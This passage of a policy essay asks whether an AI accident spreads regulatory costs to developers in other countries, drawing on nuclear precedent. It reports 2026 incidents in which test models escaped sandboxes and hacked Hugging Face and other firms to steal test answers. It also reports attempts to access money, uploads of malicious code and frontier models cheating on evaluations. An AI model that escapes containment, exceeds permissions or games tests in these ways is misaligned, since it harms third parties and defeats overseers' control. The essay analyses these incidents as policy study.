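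Even a short pause could seriously damage a developer. Chinese nuclear companies were able to resume building after their government halted approvals for 19 months. But if Schneier is right that the American lead is only a few months, a developer that had to stop for 19 months could find its best model obsolete. The same risk would make its government reluctant to order such a pause.

### Whether people would blame AI or one company

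Blame for one company would have different effects from blame for its whole industry, though the forum post tends to treat them as the same thing. If people thought that one AI developer had been reckless, its competitors could win its customers within days, and would have good reason to tell the public that their own models were different. A French utility had nothing to gain from TEPCO's disgrace after Fukushima, because it could not win customers in Tokyo.

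Nuclear operators told the public the same thing after Chernobyl, and many people did not believe them, even though they had a good technical argument. AI developers would have a harder time persuading people that a disaster was one company's mistake, because several of them have said for years that AI in general might destroy humanity. The polls on data centres also suggest that Americans dislike the whole industry. But those polls were taken before any disaster and in only one country, and Germans and Americans drew very different conclusions from Fukushima.

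### A week without electricity

Suppose an American company's AI agent disables the power grids of France, Germany and Japan for a week while working on an unrelated task. People die in hospitals and unheated homes. A month later, investigators trace the attack to the American model.

Those who expect restrictions to spread would say that voters in the three countries that lost electricity will not care which company trained the model. Their governments would ban it, then require a licence for every other powerful model and halt new training runs until they had written the rules. The US Congress would hold hearings and pass its own law. Countries that kept their electricity would copy the rules because their grids have the same weaknesses. China might also join an agreement if its leaders concluded that a Chinese AI system could cut off China's electricity.

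People who doubt that a disaster would restrict developers in other countries would expect the three governments to ban the American model and fund French, German and Japanese developers to make their countries less dependent on the United States. They would expect the US government to fine the company but let it continue, arguing that China would otherwise take the lead. Chinese companies would offer their own models as replacements, and electricity companies everywhere would buy more AI to protect themselves.

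| Developer | If restrictions spread | If national interests decide |
|---|---|---|
| The American company responsible | Loses its licence at home and in the affected countries | Loses the affected markets, pays a fine at home and survives |
| Other American developers | Face new licences and limits on training at home and abroad | Lose some foreign customers, but face few limits at home |
| French, German and Japanese developers | Have to stop or slow their own training | Receive subsidies and gain customers |
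| Chinese developers | Need licences to sell in the affected countries, and may later face limits in China | Face no new limits in China and may speed up |

Only the last two rows of the table would be evidence that an AI disaster in one country harms developers in others. The other American developers are in the same country as the one that caused the disaster, so their losses would resemble those of Japan's other utilities after Fukushima.

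The most likely result lies between the two views. Governments whose citizens had spent a week without power would have to do something visible, and testing every powerful model before sale would be easier to defend than testing only American ones. French and Chinese developers would then pay for safety work because of an American accident, much as Finnish and Spanish operators did after the European stress tests. The three governments might well subsidise their own developers at the same time. Limits on training in China are the least likely outcome, because the Chinese government would have to agree to them, and China would have lost no electricity and might see a chance to get ahead.

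This would change if investigators found that unknown people had downloaded a Chinese model, removed its safeguards and used it against the grids. Governments would then have no company in control of the system to restrain, and would be more likely to restrict publishing models for anyone to download. That would harm French and American companies that publish their models this way, but largely spare those that keep theirs on their own servers. Downloadable models would give governments something specific to ban, as the RBMK reactor did after Chernobyl, but nobody could shut down the copies already in circulation.

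## What governments and companies did after the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026

Governments have already had to deal with small AI incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were testing had broken into other organisations' computer systems. Both companies are American, so any new restrictions on French or Chinese developers because of these incidents would be an example of developers being harmed by incidents in another country. This is a weak test of what would follow a disaster, because the incidents did little damage. A government that responds mildly to a minor incident might do far more after one that killed people.

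### What happened in July 2026

Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had attacked it. Five days later OpenAI said that the attackers were its own models. OpenAI had been testing how well two models could hack, with their usual safeguards removed, in an environment designed to keep them off the internet. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #78*, one was the recently released GPT-5.6 Sol and the other was a more powerful, unreleased model. Without being told to, the models got out of the environment and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test problem instead of solving it.

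Hugging Face found that the models had reached some internal data and passwords for its services. It fixed the weaknesses and reported the attack to law enforcement. The models had also broken into other companies. OpenAI apparently learned of the escape about a week after it happened, and only from Hugging Face's announcement, according to CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026). OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" and promised to support a joint investigation, as Fatimah (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*.

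Anthropic then began searching its own records on 23 July. It stopped all its hacking tests the same day, after finding signs that its model Claude had reached the internet. By its own account, it had identified three incidents by the next day, the earliest from April, and it notified the organisations concerned on 27 July. One model had tried to access money without permission and had uploaded malicious code to a software repository. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the internet access to a mistake in a test environment that another company had set up. It also mentions a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported on 4 August. The institute had deliberately given Anthropic's Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online.

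Before it reviewed its test runs, Anthropic would have counted as an accident-free developer. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) reports that the review found three incidents in more than 141,000 runs, or about one per 47,000. At that rate, a developer that had done 1,000 such runs would have only a 2 percent chance of an incident, so outsiders could learn almost nothing from its clean record about how careful it was. This is only an illustration, because the true odds depend on how each company sets up its tests.

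A developer may also have had an incident and not disclosed it. CNAS notes that companies face strong pressure to disclose an incident that harms somebody else, but can hide one that stays within their own systems. Fallout revealed the Chernobyl accident within days, but nothing comparable would reveal an escape inside a company's own network. It is therefore harder to tell which AI developers are accident-free than which nuclear operators are.

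### The response in the United States

American lawmakers proposed rules for the whole industry. The Frontier Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would let the government suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to be able to slow down or shut off their systems. Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would require companies to disclose serious incidents. He introduced it on 25 June, almost four weeks before OpenAI's announcement, so Congress was interested in such rules before the incidents.

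The proposals would fill a gap. CNAS wrote in late July that the US government had no oversight of the capabilities of companies' internal models, although one of the models that escaped was more powerful than anything OpenAI had released. If Congress passed such laws, Google and Meta would have to obey them because of what OpenAI and Anthropic had done. This shared fate would extend beyond US companies only if Congress also applied the laws to foreign companies that sell their models in the United States.

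The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, used its existing power to investigate unfair or deceptive business practices, so it did not have to wait for Congress. By the end of September it had confirmed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, according to *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), an article on Bot Mutiny, a site that follows AI incidents. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents about safety incidents. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives too, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

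A legal nonprofit sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face violated California's computer crime law. OpenAI says the suit has no merit. If the nonprofit won, the court would be punishing the company responsible, and other developers would learn only that they could face the same claim if their models escaped.

Some actions against data centres in the same weeks were probably not reactions to the incidents. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, imposed a one-year moratorium on large new data centres in the state. On 18 July, three days before OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face, people held 142 protests against data centres across 42 states. The protesters mainly complained about electricity bills, noise, pollution and water.

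The White House was also reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The Center for AI Safety links the idea to accusations that Chinese companies were copying the abilities of American models, and to worries that Chinese models would become more widely used than American ones. Developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba would lose American users soon after an American accident, but both concerns would have existed even if OpenAI's test environment had not failed.

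### The European Commission's questions

On 2 August 2026, 12 days after OpenAI's disclosure, the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The timing was a coincidence, since the EU had adopted the Act in 2024. Well before August, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, had said that developers would soon have to answer the office's requests, according to Agence Europe. A regulation on how the Commission evaluates models and conducts cases that may end in a fine took effect on 10 August (Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces it), but officials had almost certainly drafted it before the incidents.

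The incidents influenced what the European Commission said and asked. On 31 July, the day after Anthropic's disclosure, senior officials said that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks (Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026)). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, providers of models with "systemic risk" received extra questions. This is the EU AI Act's category for the most capable models, and a model is presumed to belong to it if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

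The Commission asked some of the leading developers how they prevented people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside testers, and how they monitored a model's use after release. Virkkunen described these questions in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

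It is less clear which companies had to answer the safety questions. On 9 October Virkkunen said the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, including whether models ran in environments they could not break out of, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Virkkunen also told journalists that several Chinese companies had received binding requests, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). She did not make clear whether those companies had to answer about safety, copyright or both. Mistral, the leading French developer, did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted it.

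If a Chinese or French developer had to explain how it contained its models, this was probably a mild case of cross-border shared fate. The Commission would probably not have asked about models breaking out without the July incidents, and a company that had no part in them would have spent staff time and legal fees answering. But the AI Act already allowed the Commission to ask, and the copyright questions show that it was going to use its new powers anyway. So the incidents probably changed the questions more than the number of companies that received them.

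The European stress tests covered every nuclear operator, but the Commission did not send its request to every AI provider. Virkkunen said this was because the Commission had already been in very close contact with some of them. A developer that cooperated early could therefore avoid a formal request.

The Commission can fine a company that does not answer. For breaches of the Act's main rules on these models, the maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million for companies with turnover below €500 million. A company with €40 billion in sales could be fined up to €1.2 billion, and one with €200 million up to €15 million, or 7.5 percent of its sales. A small developer that shared the blame for a large company's accident could therefore be fined a larger share of its sales than the large company, but only if the small developer had broken the rules itself.

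The Commission's demands on OpenAI and Anthropic became more specific in the autumn. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents about the July incidents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient. It asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

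These investigations would be the harshest official response so far outside the United States, but they would not be an example of shared fate, because OpenAI and Anthropic would each be investigated for their own incidents.

### Whether the AI Act covers testing

OpenAI and Anthropic may have a good defence under the EU's AI Act, which exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The incidents happened during tests. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026) that the Act clearly does not cover testing, and that lawmakers had not foreseen agents escaping from tests. He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a developer has put an agent into service when the agent escapes.

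An anonymous Commission official replied that the AI Office would not police tests themselves, but thought the Act would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and OpenAI's incident affected customers in the EU. Bot Mutiny reports that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory.

The virus comparison is a good argument for having a law that covers escapes, but it does not show that this law covers them. Scannell's reading seems closer to the purpose of the exemption, at least for the model OpenAI had not released. It is less convincing for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public when OpenAI disclosed the incident. The Commission may also be able to argue that the incidents were a failure to assess risks during internal research, a possibility that people familiar with the case described to Bloomberg. The issue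 would then be the company's precautions rather than the escaped agent.

This dispute could matter more to developers elsewhere than any fine. If the Commission wins, Mistral and Alibaba will have to assume that an escape during their own tests could lead to a case under the AI Act. They would then have reason to spend more on containment because of what American models did, even without a new law. If the Commission loses, it could ask the European Parliament and member states to amend the Act to cover such escapes, and the amended law would apply to every developer that sells in the EU. Either way, other companies might pay for precautions that they arguably should have taken already, as European nuclear operators did after the stress tests.

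In an open letter to EU leaders, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, including Stuart Russell, urged the Commission to go further and use its full powers, up to removing models from the market. They also want the EU to be able to check what developers report about themselves, because the strictest duties depend on those reports. They argue that these measures would benefit European companies. That is plausible if enforcement falls mainly on American rivals, but European companies would then be gaining from their rivals' losses instead of sharing them.

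### Talks between governments

The incidents gave the EU a new argument for global rules. Virkkunen said that incidents such as the Hugging Face attack often cross borders and would probably happen again, and that the EU was pursuing the issue through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. The Financial Times reported that EU officials saw a better chance of a global pact after Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, according to Uuk. Voter surveys suggested that concern about AI and data centres had helped the Democrats. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI. A global agreement could restrict developers in many countries, including those that have had no accidents, but so far the EU and Canada have only called for one.

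After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents (Axios 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November President Trump said that he and President Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details (Thorbecke 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). Neither announcement placed a specific duty on Chinese developers. The channel resembles the convention on reporting nuclear accidents that governments adopted after Chernobyl, and that convention did not close any reactors.

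Elsewhere, most of the main AI rules predate the July incidents. China has required companies to register public chatbots since 2023. Japan passed an AI law in May 2025, India published guidelines that November, and South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Only later changes to these rules could be consequences of the incidents.

Britain was in an awkward position because its own AI Security Institute had been running the test in which Mythos 5 misbehaved. According to CNAS, the institute had also published research in July finding that every frontier model it tested cheated or tried to. This gives governments a reason to worry about all developers, not just the two that had incidents, much as finding the same weak valve in every reactor would give regulators a reason to worry about all nuclear operators. It would justify restrictions on other AI companies far better than the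 mere fact that they are in the same industry.

### DeepSeek, Grok and the American order to Anthropic

Governments also acted against AI companies in three earlier cases. The first involved DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose chatbot became popular around the world in January 2025. On 30 January, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' personal data. In February, DeepSeek suspended new downloads in South Korea for about ten weeks after the country's privacy regulator raised concerns. Taiwan and Australia banned DeepSeek from government devices on security grounds.

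The Italian authority had blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023, so it was not singling out a Chinese company. The Taiwanese and Australian bans had more to do with DeepSeek being Chinese. Even if those governments had also banned Alibaba's models, the harm would have spread only among Chinese companies.

Around the start of 2026, users made sexualised images of real people, including children, with Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January. India's government demanded that X remove the material, and regulators in Britain and the EU opened formal investigations under existing laws on online platforms. These actions all targeted xAI rather than AI developers in general.

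Britain also rushed to bring into force a law, passed by Parliament in 2025, that made it an offence to create such images, and it went ahead with plans to ban tools designed to make them. These rules apply to anyone subject to British law, whatever country they are in, but they don't harm developers whose image generators refuse to undress people. A government can therefore respond to a scandal without harming developers that have had no accidents, provided it can define the harm precisely. That is much harder to do for models that might escape than for images of real people without their clothes.

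The June 2026 case is different again because no accident came before it. On 12 June Anthropic suspended access to two of its most powerful models after an order from the US Department of Commerce, which cited national security. Users in Europe and elsewhere lost access, according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). News.at's *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle* (2026) names the models as Mythos and Fable and notes that Anthropic's AI is known for finding weaknesses in security systems. The US government was apparently worried that people would misuse the models.

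This case hurt European customers but stood to benefit European developers. The Commission warned that such measures should not discriminate against partners. Virkkunen said the episode showed the need for Europe's "technological sovereignty", and she wanted the EU to act quickly to become less dependent on foreign technology. A government that draws this lesson from a shock has reason to support Mistral and very little reason to restrict it. After Fukushima, no European government thought it needed more domestically built reactors because Japanese ones had become unreliable.

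| Case | Official response | New rule or existing power | Who was affected | Cross-border shared fate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's data practices, 2025 | Blocks, paused downloads and bans on government devices | Existing powers | DeepSeek | No |
| Sexualised images made with Grok, early 2026 | Temporary blocks and investigations; Britain also tightened its criminal law | Mostly existing powers | X and xAI, plus anyone offering tools for making such images | No, except perhaps for makers of similar tools |
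| Order to Anthropic, June 2026 | The US government cut off access to two models | An order to one company | Anthropic and its customers | No; foreign rivals may have gained |
| July 2026 incidents: United States | FTC demands and bills in Congress | Existing power for the demands; the bills would be new rules | OpenAI and Anthropic, and potentially other American developers | No, unless new laws also cover foreign companies |
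| July 2026 incidents: possible EU cases | Formal investigations reported as likely in December or January | Existing power | OpenAI and Anthropic | No, because they caused the incidents |
| July 2026 incidents: EU safety questions | Binding requests to leading developers around the world | Existing power | OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers | Probably, but the burden was small |

Answering the questions in the last row cost far less than closing a reactor, or even building a new flood wall. In four of the other five rows, governments mostly acted against the company whose product or conduct had caused the problem. In the fifth, the US government restricted a US company. Sceptics of shared fate would expect this, but it was also easy to single out one company. Regulators could identify the model responsible in every case and act against its developer, and none of the incidents was frightening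 enough to make people want every model switched off.

### Whether developers answered together

Nuclear operators founded WANO a little over three years after Chernobyl. The same interval, counted from OpenAI's disclosure, ends in August 2029. It is therefore too early to say that AI developers have failed to match the nuclear industry, but their existing arrangements give some idea of how likely they are to match it.

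Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded a joint body, the Frontier Model Forum, in July 2023, three years before the incidents of July 2026. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Members have agreed to share information about weaknesses and threats. Like INPO, the Forum began as an American organisation, but it does not send teams of inspectors into its members' laboratories.

The closest developers have come to peer review was in 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's released models. Unlike WANO, they published their findings. But the tests covered the models' behaviour, and the escapes of 2026 also depended on faults in the environments where companies test models. WANO's reviewers similarly overlooked plant design before Fukushima.

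At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish how they would handle severe risks. They included OpenAI and Anthropic from the US, Mistral from France and Zhipu AI from China. Later that year, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed separate commitments through a Chinese industry alliance. Neither agreement created an organisation that could inspect its members.

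The Chinese company Baidu belonged to one American-led organisation, the Partnership on AI, from 2018 to 2020. Its members include companies, universities and campaign groups. The partnership discussed good practice and did not inspect anyone, so Baidu lost less by leaving than a nuclear operator would by leaving WANO.

Employees responded to the July incidents faster than their companies did. On 28 July, more than a thousand employees of frontier developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI might soon do AI research without human involvement and that its capabilities could then grow too quickly for anyone to oversee. Because no company or country can easily slow down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace. Unlike WANO's founders, who had kept governments out, the signatories wanted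 a government to take the lead, because a developer that slowed down would need proof that its rivals had too.

Competition law may be another obstacle, because an agreement among the leading companies to delay their next models could look like a cartel, even if they had good reasons. Nuclear operators in different countries rarely had this problem, because few of them competed with one another. CNAS suggests that the FTC and the Department of Justice publish guidance that honest cooperation on safety between developers would not raise antitrust concerns.

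That difference will probably matter most between the United States and China. American developers accuse Chinese ones of copying their models, and Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have introduced a bill to stop it. OpenAI is unlikely to let Alibaba's engineers spend two weeks inspecting its test environments, as Soviet and Western nuclear operators learned to let each other do at their plants. OpenAI could warn Alibaba about an escape without an inspection, but the new US–China incident channel runs between governments, so the warning would reach Alibaba only if both governments passed it on.
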